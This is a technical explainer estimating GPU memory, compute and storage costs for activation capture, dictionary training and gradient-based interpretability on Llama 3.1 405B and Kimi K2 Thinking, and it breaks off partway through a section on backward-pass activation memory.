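# Compute, memory and storage costs of activation-level research on models above 100 billion parameters

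## What activation-level research computes, stores and pays for

Activation-level research studies the vectors a language model computes while processing text, as well as the text it produces. Researchers copy these vectors to look for structure in them, change them to see how the output changes, or take derivatives to find which ones mattered for a given answer. Most of this work belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

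Activation-level research requires access to the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers set during training. Commercial interfaces usually return only text and perhaps some probabilities, so researchers outside the company that built a model can study its activations only if its weights are openly released and they have hardware that can run it. Above 100 billion parameters, the hardware is a serious obstacle, and few academic papers study models this large.

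The costs of activation-level research are memory to hold the model, compute to run it, disk space to store the activation vectors, and more compute to train further networks on those vectors. These costs grow with different properties of the model and the experiment, so they have to be estimated separately. For example, a model with a trillion parameters can need far less computation per word than one with 405 billion.

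### From text to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For each token, the model looks up a vector in a table. The vector's length is the model's width, $d$.

The vectors then pass through a stack of $L$ layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes a new vector of length $d$ and adds it to the old one, so that after layer $\ell$ the position holds

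$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token. Here, an activation is any vector that the model computes for one token at one point in the network, such as the residual stream after layer 40 or the output of one MLP block.

In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many parallel MLPs, called experts, in most of its layers, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model card for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 384 experts, of which the router selects 8 per token, plus one shared expert that every token uses. The parameters that one token passes through are called active parameters, and Kimi K2 Thinking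 has 32 billion of them out of about a trillion in total.

### Hooks and backward passes

A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a component of the network. PyTorch, the most common framework for this work, calls the function each time the component has computed its output. The function can save a copy of the activation, or it can return a changed vector, which the rest of the network uses instead. Adding a chosen direction to the activation to shift the model's behaviour is called steering.

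The hook itself takes very little compute, since it handles a few thousand numbers per token while the model does billions of operations around it. On a large model, deciding where to put the hook is more often the difficulty. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an interpretability company's account of its work on Kimi K2 Thinking, describes a typical case. The model does not fit on one GPU, so Goodfire used tensor parallelism, which in this case split each layer's weights across the eight GPUs of a single node (one server). In the middle of a layer, each GPU may hold only a partial result, so Goodfire copied the residual stream just after the MLP block's output was added, when the GPUs had already combined their results.

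A backward pass starts from an output, such as the score of one answer, and works back through the layers to compute gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a given activation changed slightly. To do this, the software must keep intermediate results of the forward pass in memory, so a backward pass needs more memory as well as more compute.

### What a dictionary is for

The individual coordinates of an activation are hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, which is that the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers try to undo this with a dictionary, a trained set of $m$ directions, with $m$ usually much larger than $d$. A weighted sum of a few of these directions approximately rebuilds each activation. Each direction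 is called a latent (many papers call it a feature). The dictionaries in *Circuit Tracing* hold between 300,000 and 30 million latents, and on the order of a hundred are active at any one token position.

The simplest dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs the activation it is given. Leaving out bias terms, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z,$$

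where $\sigma$ sets small or negative values to zero. Training reduces the error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero, either through a penalty or through a fixed limit on their number. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions, and many of them turn out to correspond to something a person can name.

A transcoder has the same form but a different target: it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. It therefore approximates a step of the computation, where an SAE describes a state. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the latents of one layer write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is a sum over all the layers up to it,

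$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

with $a^{\ell'}$ the latents at layer $\ell'$. Each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix, and this is where much of the expense comes from. Ameisen and colleagues warn that training a CLT "can incur significant up-front cost and effort". They consider the cost justified by the simpler circuits that result, though they add that per-layer transcoders, or even plain MLP neurons, still give useful insights.

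Dictionaries are also why the number of tokens, $T$, gets so large. Inspecting a single prompt takes a few hundred tokens, but Goodfire estimates that training an SAE takes tens of millions for smaller models and billions for one the size of Kimi K2 Thinking. The company reasons that a larger model encodes more concepts and finer distinctions, but it reports no experiment that varies the number of tokens.

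### Two example models

Llama 3.1 405B is the dense example, and Kimi K2 Thinking is the mixture-of-experts example. The Llama dimensions come from Meta's report, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists the same layer count and width. The Kimi values come from its model card.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Type | dense | mixture-of-experts |
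| Total parameters | 405 billion | about 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 32 billion |
| Layers, $L$ | 126 | 61 |
| Width, $d$ | 16,384 | 7,168 |
| Released precision | bf16 (also an FP8 version) | 4-bit integers for the expert weights |

Open-weight models from late 2026 are similar in size. The French developer Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) cites the company's documentation for 1.05 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters. Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) gives 52 billion active, but the difference is too small to matter for a budget.

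### Memory: total parameters times bytes

The memory for the weights is the total number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. For an MoE model, this total includes the experts that a particular token doesn't use, because the next token may use them and a large batch of text will use nearly all of them.

The memory needed for a model's weights depends on the number format. Bf16 ("brain floating point") uses 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, uses 1 byte. 4-bit formats, which include INT4 for integers and Nvidia's floating-point NVFP4, use half a byte. Converting weights to a smaller format is called quantization. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB in bf16, 405 GB in FP8 and a little over 200 GB in 4-bit formats, excluding activations.

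The choice of number format alone can determine whether a model fits on a given machine. Mistral offers its earlier Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, in several formats. The FP8 version runs on a single node of Nvidia B200 or H200 GPUs, and the NVFP4 version on a single node of the older H100s or A100s. The FP8 weights take up 675 GB, more than the 640 GB available on eight 80 GB H100s. The 4-bit weights need little more than half as much memory as the FP8 weights.

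Half a byte per parameter is a slight underestimate for real 4-bit files. A trillion parameters would take 500 GB at that rate, but the software developer Simon Willison gives the size of Kimi K2 Thinking as 594 GB. The earlier Kimi K2 was 1.03 TB, or about one byte per parameter. Most of the gap between 500 and 594 GB can be reconstructed from the model card. Each of 60 layers has 384 selectable experts, and each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048. That makes 1.01 trillion expert weights, or 507 GB at 4 bits. Quantized formats also store scale factors, which convert the small integers back to the right range. In a common layout, every 32 weights share one 2-byte scale. If Kimi K2 Thinking uses it, the scales add 63 GB. The remaining 23 GB or so is about right for the attention blocks, the embedding table and the other parts that Moonshot AI left unquantized.

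Some research code cannot work with 4-bit weights. Moonshot AI refers users who want higher precision to a tool that unpacks the files, but the model takes up about 2 TB in bf16.

### Compute: active parameters times tokens

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. In a forward pass each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. This gives the standard rule:

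$$\text{forward pass} \approx 2 \times \text{active parameters} \times T .$$

Llama 3.1 405B therefore needs about 810 billion FLOPs per token and Kimi K2 Thinking about 64 billion. Kimi K2 Thinking does about a thirteenth of the arithmetic despite having 2.5 times as many total parameters.

Ordinary training takes 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token. The forward pass uses 2, and the backward pass uses 2 for the gradients of the activations and 2 for the gradients of the weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a training budget of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs. Dividing this by 6 × 405 billion gives 15.6 trillion tokens, the amount of text Meta says it trained on. Such a close match suggests that Meta computed its budget with the same formula, so it is evidence that the convention is standard but only weak evidence of what the hardware actually did.

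The rule leaves out the step in which attention compares token positions. For a token with $n$ tokens before it, this step adds about $4Ldn$ FLOPs in a standard transformer. In Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 8% of the 810 billion FLOPs for the weights when $n$ is 8,000, which is small enough to ignore in a rough estimate. Near the end of a full 128,000-token context, it is more than the FLOPs for the weights.

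The time a given number of FLOPs takes also depends heavily on how the model runs. During prefill, the model processes a given text in one parallel pass, and the GPU's arithmetic speed limits how fast this goes. During generation, the model produces one token at a time, which is slower because the GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Goodfire avoided slow generation by preparing the texts beforehand and collecting activations with prefill only. Converting FLOPs to time gives a figure in GPU-hours (one GPU used for one hour), which means little without the GPU model because GPU generations differ severalfold in speed.

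### Disk: width times layers times tokens

An activation cache is a set of activations that a researcher has written to disk for later use. Its size is

$$T \times (\text{layers recorded}) \times d \times (\text{bytes per number}).$$

This formula does not include the parameter count. One residual-stream vector in bf16 takes 32,768 bytes for Llama 3.1 405B and 14,336 bytes for Kimi K2 Thinking, so the larger model again needs less space. Activations still take up far more space than the text they come from. A token of about four characters produces 33 kB of activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, and 4.1 MB across all 126 layers.

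Moonshot AI's 4-bit format does not shrink the activation cache because it quantizes only the weights. For 3 billion tokens at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, the formula gives 43 TB in bf16. Goodfire reports about 33 TB for the same job after compression, so the estimate is roughly right but somewhat high.

### Training on what was stored

A dictionary is itself a neural network, so the 6-FLOP rule applies to its training, using the dictionary's parameter count instead of the model's. An SAE has about $2md$ parameters, split between an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix. The compute needed to train it depends on the number of latents, the language model's width and the number of training tokens, but not directly on the language model's total parameter count. With enough latents, training the dictionary can take more compute than running the model that supplied the activations.

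Caching activations is worthwhile when a researcher trains on them more than once, which is known as replay. Each further pass uses compute to train the dictionary again, but the language model does not have to rerun.

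## Estimating GPU memory to load a model and read its activations

Before a researcher can store activations or train a dictionary on them, the model has to fit in GPU memory with room left over for the hooks. The memory goes to the weights, the key-value cache, the working buffers and the captured activations. It makes sense to add them up in that order, because the weights usually decide which server to rent:

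$$M \approx P\,b_w + t\,(k + c\,d\,b_a) + B .$$

Here $P$ is the total number of parameters, $b_w$ is the number of bytes per parameter, and $t$ is the number of tokens in memory at once across all the texts in a batch. Each token takes $k$ bytes of key-value cache, plus $d$ numbers of $b_a$ bytes each for each of the $c$ captured layers. $B$ is the memory for the working buffers.

### Working through the terms

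The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take 810 GB in bf16, and those of Kimi K2 Thinking take 594 GB as released. For quantized models, file sizes are a safer guide than parameter counts, because developers rarely quantize all the weights. Meta's FP8 version of Llama, for example, leaves the attention blocks in bf16, so it takes about 490 GB instead of the 405 GB expected at one byte per parameter.

The key-value cache holds the key and value vectors that attention reuses for later tokens. For each token, Llama 3.1 405B stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for 8 heads in each of its 126 layers. In bf16 that is 2 × 8 × 128 × 126 × 2 bytes, or 516 kB per token. Kimi K2 Thinking compresses keys and values into 576 numbers per layer, or 70 kB per token. Tensor parallelism can split Llama's eight heads across eight GPUs, one per GPU, but servers commonly keep a full copy of Kimi's compressed cache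 on every GPU. A researcher who only runs prefill in plain PyTorch can turn the cache off.

Working buffers are the intermediate results that the GPU discards as it moves from layer to layer. The largest ones in Llama 3.1 405B come from the MLP, which expands each token to two vectors of 53,248 numbers. For 4,096 tokens, these take 0.9 GB, spread over the GPUs. Attention can need far more if the software stores its full table of scores. With 128 heads, the table takes 4.3 GB per layer at 4,096 tokens and 4.4 TB at 131,072 tokens, since it grows with the square of the sequence length. Fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention never store the whole table. With a fused kernel, 3 to 5 GB per GPU is a reasonable first guess for all the buffers, including those for communication between GPUs.

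The formula for the size of the activation cache on disk also gives the memory needed for captured activations, counting only the tokens currently in memory. A safety margin of about 10% covers fragmentation and unequal loads. The best check is to run the longest text in the dataset once and read the peak memory PyTorch recorded.

### Which servers hold the two models

An H100 has 80 GB of memory and an H200 has 141 GB. Published figures for the newer cards vary a little with the server, from 180 to 192 GB for a B200 and from roughly 270 to 288 GB for a B300. The table uses 180 GB and 288 GB, and shows how much memory eight GPUs have left after loading the weights.

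| Eight GPUs | Total memory | Llama 3.1 405B, bf16 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 4-bit | Kimi K2 Thinking, bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | does not fit | 46 GB left | does not fit |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 318 GB left | 534 GB left | does not fit |
| B200 | 1,440 GB | 630 GB left | 846 GB left | does not fit |
| B300 | 2,304 GB | 1,494 GB left | 1,710 GB left | about 240 GB left |

Some of these configurations leave little memory free. Kimi K2 Thinking leaves under 6 GB on each H100, and working buffers alone could use that up, so H200s are safer. In bf16 the model takes about 2.06 TB, which would leave only about 100 GB free on a B300 server at the lower end of the published memory range.

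Researchers with only H100s can run Llama 3.1 405B in bf16 by splitting it across two nodes, as Meta did with 16 GPUs. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, say that running a 530-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision takes 1 TB of GPU memory. They add that researchers must also adapt their experiment code to the way the model is split.

### When captured activations start to matter

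Hooks add very little memory for a single text of ordinary length. The table gives the memory for 4,096 tokens and for 131,072 tokens, which could be one text at Llama's full context length or 32 texts of 4,096 tokens.

| | Llama, 4,096 tokens | Llama, 131,072 tokens | Kimi, 4,096 tokens | Kimi, 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 134 MB | 4.3 GB | 59 MB | 1.9 GB |
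| Residual stream, all layers | 17 GB | 541 GB | 3.6 GB | 115 GB |
| Key-value cache | 2.1 GB | 68 GB | 0.3 GB | 9.2 GB |
| Saved logits, 32-bit | 2.1 GB | 67 GB | 2.7 GB | 86 GB |

At 4,096 tokens, saving activations from all 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B takes 2% as much memory as the weights, because each token adds only $d$ numbers per layer, while a layer contains billions of parameters. The weights stay the same size, but everything else grows with the number of tokens. At 131,072 tokens, saving activations from every layer takes two-thirds as much memory as the model itself.

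Logits are the model's next-token scores, about 128,000 per position in Llama and 164,000 in Kimi K2 Thinking. Some code keeps them for every position by default. In a single-layer experiment on Kimi, these logits take 46 times as much memory as the activations, so it's worth requesting only the last position's logits or skipping the output step.

One GPU can also run out of memory when the eight together have enough. On eight H200s, Llama's weights take 101 GB per GPU. If one GPU holds the captures from all layers for a 4,096-token text, it needs another 17 GB, plus a few GB for cache and buffers. That uses about 123 GB of its 141 GB, and a second text of that length would not fit. Inference servers leave less room. By default, vLLM, an open-source server, reserves about 90% of each GPU for the weights and key-value cache, so only about 14 GB of an H200 remains for a hook's copies. Lowering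 the setting to 80% leaves 28 GB.

The usual way to avoid this is to move each activation to CPU memory soon after the hook copies it, so the GPU needs only a small staging buffer. Goodfire reserved a pool of GPU memory for this purpose and used a separate thread to move the vectors while the model kept running. If the connection to the CPU is too slow, the waiting tensors fill the GPU's memory and eventually block the computation, as Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*.

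### Reading a whole vector from a split model

Tensor parallelism leaves some of the vectors inside a layer incomplete on each GPU. It splits the first MLP matrices by neuron, so with eight GPUs, each one computes 6,656 of the 53,248 MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 405B. A hook on their activations returns a vector that is obviously too short.

The next step is more dangerous. Each GPU multiplies its own neurons by its part of the second MLP matrix and gets a vector $y_i$ of full width $d$. This is only a partial sum, and the block's real output is

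$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{8} y_i .$$

The GPUs compute the sum in a communication step called an all-reduce, which leaves a copy of $y$ on each one. If a hook runs before this step, it returns a vector with the right length but the wrong values, and PyTorch raises no error.

The safest place for a hook is therefore after the all-reduce, once the layer has added $y$ to the residual stream. Every GPU has the same complete vector there, so saving it from one GPU is enough. Steering requires the same change on every GPU, because each continues with its own copy. If only one GPU adds the steering vector, the copies differ from then on. If all eight add it before the all-reduce, the sum contains it eight times.

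vLLM has a further complication. It passes the latest block's output and the residual from before that block as two separate tensors. In *VERS* (2026), a study of steering in reasoning models, the hook edits the sum of the two, and in mixture-of-experts layers it acts only after the model has combined the experts' outputs. It's easy to miss this. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes example code for Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM that keeps only the first tensor a layer returns. If the layer returns the two tensors separately, this code saves the latest MLP output instead of the residual stream.

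Researchers can catch most of these mistakes by first testing a small model with the same architecture, such as Llama 3.1 8B. They run it once on a single GPU in plain PyTorch and once on two GPUs with the intended software, then check that the captured vectors agree up to rounding error.

### Choosing the software

Plain PyTorch hooks are the simplest option and work with most open models through Hugging Face's Transformers library. They can read only the inputs and outputs of modules, the named building blocks of the code. Yu and colleagues list attention scores as inaccessible when the model uses a fused kernel. To get the scores, a researcher can switch to slower unfused attention, or save the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares, and recompute the scores for a few heads.

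Interpretability libraries make complicated experiments easier to write. NNsight gives access to every module's inputs, outputs and gradients inside one block of code. In an example by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, changing three neurons takes three lines with NNsight and six with plain hooks. More importantly, NNsight keeps the experiment's code separate from the code that distributes the model, so the same experiment can run locally or on a remote service that already holds the weights. TransformerLens offers ready-made hook points throughout the models it supports.

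Inference servers such as vLLM and SGLang are much faster, which is why Goodfire built on SGLang to collect billions of activations. Part of their speed comes from CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the server replays without returning to Python, so Python hooks don't run during replay. The simple fix is eager mode, which turns the graphs off and runs the Python code on every pass. Goodfire left CUDA graphs unsupported, reasoning that they mainly help generation and its job needed only prefill.

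In 2026 researchers no longer have to modify a server for most common jobs. SGLang accepts ordinary PyTorch hooks in its startup settings, and they run on every forward pass, according to SGLang's *Model Hooks*. vLLM can save the hidden states of chosen layers to files. By default it saves them only for the prompt's tokens, which suits prefill jobs, but an option adds the generated tokens. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* explains that this feature reuses the mechanism that passes hidden states to a small draft model, which vLLM uses to speed up generation. ProjectDMX, which makes a competing tool, calls the feature "a strong baseline".

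Steering and access to other tensors need an add-on. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents an IBM plug-in that captures hidden states, captures queries and keys, or steers. The plug-in builds these operations into the CUDA graphs, but custom Python hooks still require eager mode. vLLM-Lens supports models split over several GPUs and nodes, but adding a new kind of hook requires editing its source code. vLLM-Lens' *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference* recommends NNsight or TransformerLens for more flexibility.

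A server can capture activations with little slowdown. DMI-Lib, a tool by Yu and colleagues, copies tensors with a GPU operation instead of a Python function. They measured 0.4% to 6.8% overhead in offline batches and about 6% in moderate online use. In their tests of Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM, hooks on the residual stream and MLP left the model's output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on queries and keys caused small differences in bf16 because they stopped the software from merging some operations.

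For a few hundred prompts with unusual interventions, NNsight or plain hooks will usually save the researcher more time than they add in GPU time. An inference server makes more sense for reading the residual stream over millions of tokens. Experiments that need gradients generally have to use PyTorch or an interpretability library, because inference servers don't keep what a backward pass needs.

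### What quantized weights do to activations

Quantization can halve or quarter the number of GPUs needed, but it also changes the model being studied, so a finding about a 4-bit model's activations may not hold for the bf16 model, or vice versa.

The most direct measurement of how quantization affects SAE latents is in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026). Duan used existing SAEs to compare latents in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on the same text before and after rounding each model's weights. The SAEs stayed fixed, so any change in a latent came from the model. Duan counted a latent as surviving if its activations before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9, and as damaged if the correlation was below 0.5.

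| Gemma-2-2B weights | Latents that survive | Latents damaged | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7-bit | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6-bit | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5-bit | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4-bit | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though nearly a fifth of the latents no longer passed the test. Latents with low peak activations were the most likely to fail. At 6 bits, only 5% of the quarter with the lowest peaks still passed, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest.

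The 4-bit result probably overstates the damage from the formats people use on large models. Duan rounded weights to the nearest level with one scale per output channel, which covers thousands of weights in a large layer. Practical 4-bit formats often use one scale for every few dozen weights. A 46% rise in perplexity would also be unacceptable in a released model. The perplexity comparison is shaky, since the unquantized Gemma model scored 459 under one evaluation method and 46 under another. The correlations don't depend on the choice of method, and they are good evidence that a model can change internally while its output still looks normal.

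Lowering a model's precision changes single directions less than it changes individual latents. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) computed steering vectors separately at each precision for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The 8-bit vectors had similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit ones. For NF4, a 4-bit format designed for normally distributed weights, the range was 0.945 to 0.990. Lower precision could still greatly reduce a model's abilities. Without steering, Mistral 7B's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 54.5% to 36.5% in NF4.

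These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how much two estimates of the same direction would differ anyway. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for directions that researchers compute as the difference between two groups' average activations. For estimates from separate halves of the data, the expected similarity is

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d},$$

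where $n$ is the number of prompts per group and $\rho$ is the distance between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. Varshney applied this to the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With 89 prompts per group, sampling alone would give a similarity of about 0.98. The 8-bit direction had a similarity of 0.9999 with the original, so Varshney detected no change. The 4-bit direction came out at 0.9647, below what sampling noise explained, so it had really rotated, though not far.

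*One Vector or Many?* (2026) reports a similar gap between the formats. Average activations moved by 2–3% with 8-bit weights and by 7–11% with NF4, but steering to reduce toxic output still worked in both. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025), a broader survey of models of up to 7 billion parameters, found almost no change in the share of neurons that stay near zero, and nothing drastic enough to discourage quantization. This doesn't contradict Duan, because the number of inactive neurons can stay the same while the active ones change what they respond to.

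Classifiers trained on activations may need recalibration even when they rank examples as well as before. In a constructed example, Varshney shifted all of a classifier's scores by the same amount. The ranking didn't change, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55%.

Some formats round activations as well as weights, as Meta's FP8 version of Llama 3.1 405B does in its feed-forward layers. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, tested coarser rounding, to 4-bit activations, on small models. With the best settings, perplexity rose by 6–16%, while accuracy on questions that needed stored knowledge fell by 10–23%. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) found that even running the model in 16-bit precision (bf16) instead of 32-bit changed which features a newly trained SAE recovered.

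For Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit weights look reasonable for exploration and work on steering vectors. Claims about individual latents of the bf16 model should use bf16 activations, at least for a sample. With 4-bit weights, computing the directions or training the dictionary on the quantized model itself is better. Because the evidence comes mostly from models under 10 billion parameters, directly comparing quantized and bf16 activations on a few thousand tokens is worthwhile at 405 billion.

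Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking to work with 4-bit expert weights, so the 4-bit model is the original, and unpacking the file to bf16 doesn't restore any lost precision.

### Keeping part of the model in CPU memory

If the weights don't fit on the GPU, CPU offloading can keep some of them in the server's CPU memory and copy each layer to the GPU when the forward pass reaches it. This doesn't change the results but can be very slow, because the weights have to cross the PCIe link between CPU and GPU. A fifth-generation link carries about 50 GB per second in practice, while an H100 reads its own memory at about 3,350 GB per second.

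Running Llama 3.1 405B in bf16 on a single H100 means sending nearly all 810 GB through that link on every forward pass, which takes about 16 seconds. The relative slowdown depends on the number of tokens in the pass. Prefill on 4,096 tokens needs about 8 seconds of arithmetic at 40% of the GPU's peak speed, so copying at least doubles the time. A batch of 8,000 tokens needs about 16 seconds of arithmetic, which could in principle overlap completely with the copying. Generation repeats the transfer for each token, so a 1,000-token answer would take about four and a half hours.

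Eight H100s are much faster because they need to offload only about 250 GB and each GPU has its own link, so the transfer takes about 0.6 seconds per pass. That is tolerable for prefill, but generation would still be around 20 times slower than on GPUs that hold the whole model. These estimates are based on hardware speeds, and real software will usually be slower because it overlaps copying and arithmetic imperfectly.

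During generation, offloading works better for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones, because each token uses only a few experts. This advantage mostly disappears in prefill, when a large batch needs nearly all the experts. For Kimi K2 Thinking, that means moving most of its 594 GB of weights to the GPU.

### Common failures

Many capture errors produce plausible files instead of a crash, so it helps to know the symptoms.

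| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors have length $d$ but don't match a single-GPU run | The hook read a partial sum | Move it after the all-reduce |
| The cache is eight times too large, with repeated vectors | Every GPU saved its copy | Save from one GPU |
| Vectors are much smaller than expected in vLLM | The hook left out the residual | Add the two tensors |
| The hook runs once or not at all | The server replays a CUDA graph | Use eager mode or a compatible plug-in |
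| Activations belong to the wrong text | The server joined several texts into one batch | Record where each text begins and ends |
| Memory use climbs with every batch | A saved slice keeps the whole tensor in memory | Copy the slice before storing it |
| The run crashes on one long prompt | Memory grows with the number of tokens | Test the longest prompt first |
| No module exists for a single expert | The software fused the experts | Hook the whole block, or recompute the expert |

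Out-of-memory crashes on long prompts often come hours into a run that seemed stable. Memory use peaks during prefill, before the model produces its first new token, as Denneman describes in *Understanding Activation Memory in Mixture of Experts Models*. Servers can limit the size of the working buffers by splitting a long prompt into chunks, but the GPU will still run out of memory if a hook keeps every chunk's activations on it. Running the longest texts first makes the failure happen in the first minute.

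Fast implementations fuse many experts by stacking their weights into one large tensor and running them in a single operation, so no expert has a separate module for a hook to attach to. The block's input and combined output remain accessible. To study one expert, a researcher can save the block's input and the router's choices, then multiply the relevant vectors by that expert's weights afterwards. An expert in Kimi K2 Thinking has only 44 million parameters, so this recomputation easily fits on one GPU.

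## Estimating the memory and compute of a backward pass

A server that can hold a model and save selected activations with hooks may still run out of memory when a researcher computes gradients, because a backward pass needs intermediate results from every layer it crosses.

### Which methods need gradients

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much the output changes. For example, the prompts might name different countries, and the output measured might be the difference between the logits of their capitals. Each component needs its own forward pass, so patching them all quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion components in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, counting each MLP neuron once per position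 in a 1,024-token prompt. Counted the same way, Llama 3.1 405B has 6.9 billion.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one gradient:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{M}}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the component's activations on the two prompts and $\mathcal{M}$ is the score. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives the same count for the version that scores connections between components, however many connections there are.

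The estimate fails where the score responds to a large change but not to a tiny one, because the gradient there is close to zero. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The usual advice is 20 to 300 points. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that three were enough to find circuits and used five to be safe.

The number of passes also depends on what the researcher interpolates. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes one version that interpolates the model's input and another that interpolates each layer's activations separately. With five interpolation points, Llama 3.1 405B needs 5 forward and backward passes for the input version and 630 for the layer version. Treating each attention head separately takes far more. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) gives a figure of 10,240 backward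 passes per prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, with ten points for each of 1,024 heads. At ten points per head, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 161,000 for its 16,128 heads.

Attribution graphs and end-to-end dictionary training also need gradients. Attribution graphs trace how latents influence each other on one prompt, and end-to-end training uses a loss based on the dictionary's effect on the model's output.

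### What frozen weights save

Most of the cost of a backward pass comes from linear layers. If a layer computes $Y = XW^\top$ and $G$ is the gradient of the score with respect to $Y$, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{M}}{\partial W} = G^\top X, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{M}}{\partial X} = GW .$$

Ordinary training takes 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token, and each product accounts for 2 of them. A researcher studying a fixed model needs only $GW$, so a forward and backward pass through frozen weights takes about 4. That is 1.6 trillion FLOPs per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 128 billion for Kimi K2 Thinking.

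Freezing the weights saves even more memory. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 12 bytes per parameter for ordinary mixed-precision training: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for the Adam optimizer's running averages. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be 4.9 TB. With frozen weights, only the 810 GB for the weights remains of that.

PyTorch computes gradients for the weights by default, and storing them takes another 810 GB unless the researcher freezes the weights. Once all the weights are frozen, the code has to mark some activation as needing a gradient, usually the output of the embedding table. If the experiment concerns only later layers, marking the residual stream at layer 80 instead saves memory, because PyTorch then keeps no activations from the layers below for the backward pass.

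Computing $GW$ doesn't require $X$, so linear layers with frozen weights don't need to store their inputs. Nonlinear steps still do, because their derivatives depend on their inputs. Normalization needs its input, and attention needs its queries, keys and values. The MLPs in both example models are gated, so they compute two vectors $g$ and $u$ and multiply them as $\text{SiLU}(g)\odot u$, where SiLU is a smooth activation function. The gradient for $u$ depends on $g$, and the gradient for $g$ depends on both, so the software has to store both vectors.

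### Activation memory per layer

The standard estimate comes from Nvidia researchers. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, add up everything that one transformer layer stores for training in 16-bit precision:

$$\text{bytes per layer} = sbh\left(34 + \frac{5as}{h}\right),$$

where $s$ is the number of tokens per text, $b$ the number of texts, $h$ the model's width (called $d$ above) and $a$ the number of attention heads.

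The second term is for the table of attention scores. For Llama 3.1 405B at 4,096 tokens it comes to 160, nearly five times the 34 for everything else, and adds 1.35 TB over all the layers. Memory-efficient attention kernels such as FlashAttention remove this term by recomputing the table in small blocks during the backward pass. The remaining term gives

$$34 \times 4{,}096 \times 16{,}384 \times 126 \approx 288\ \text{GB}.$$

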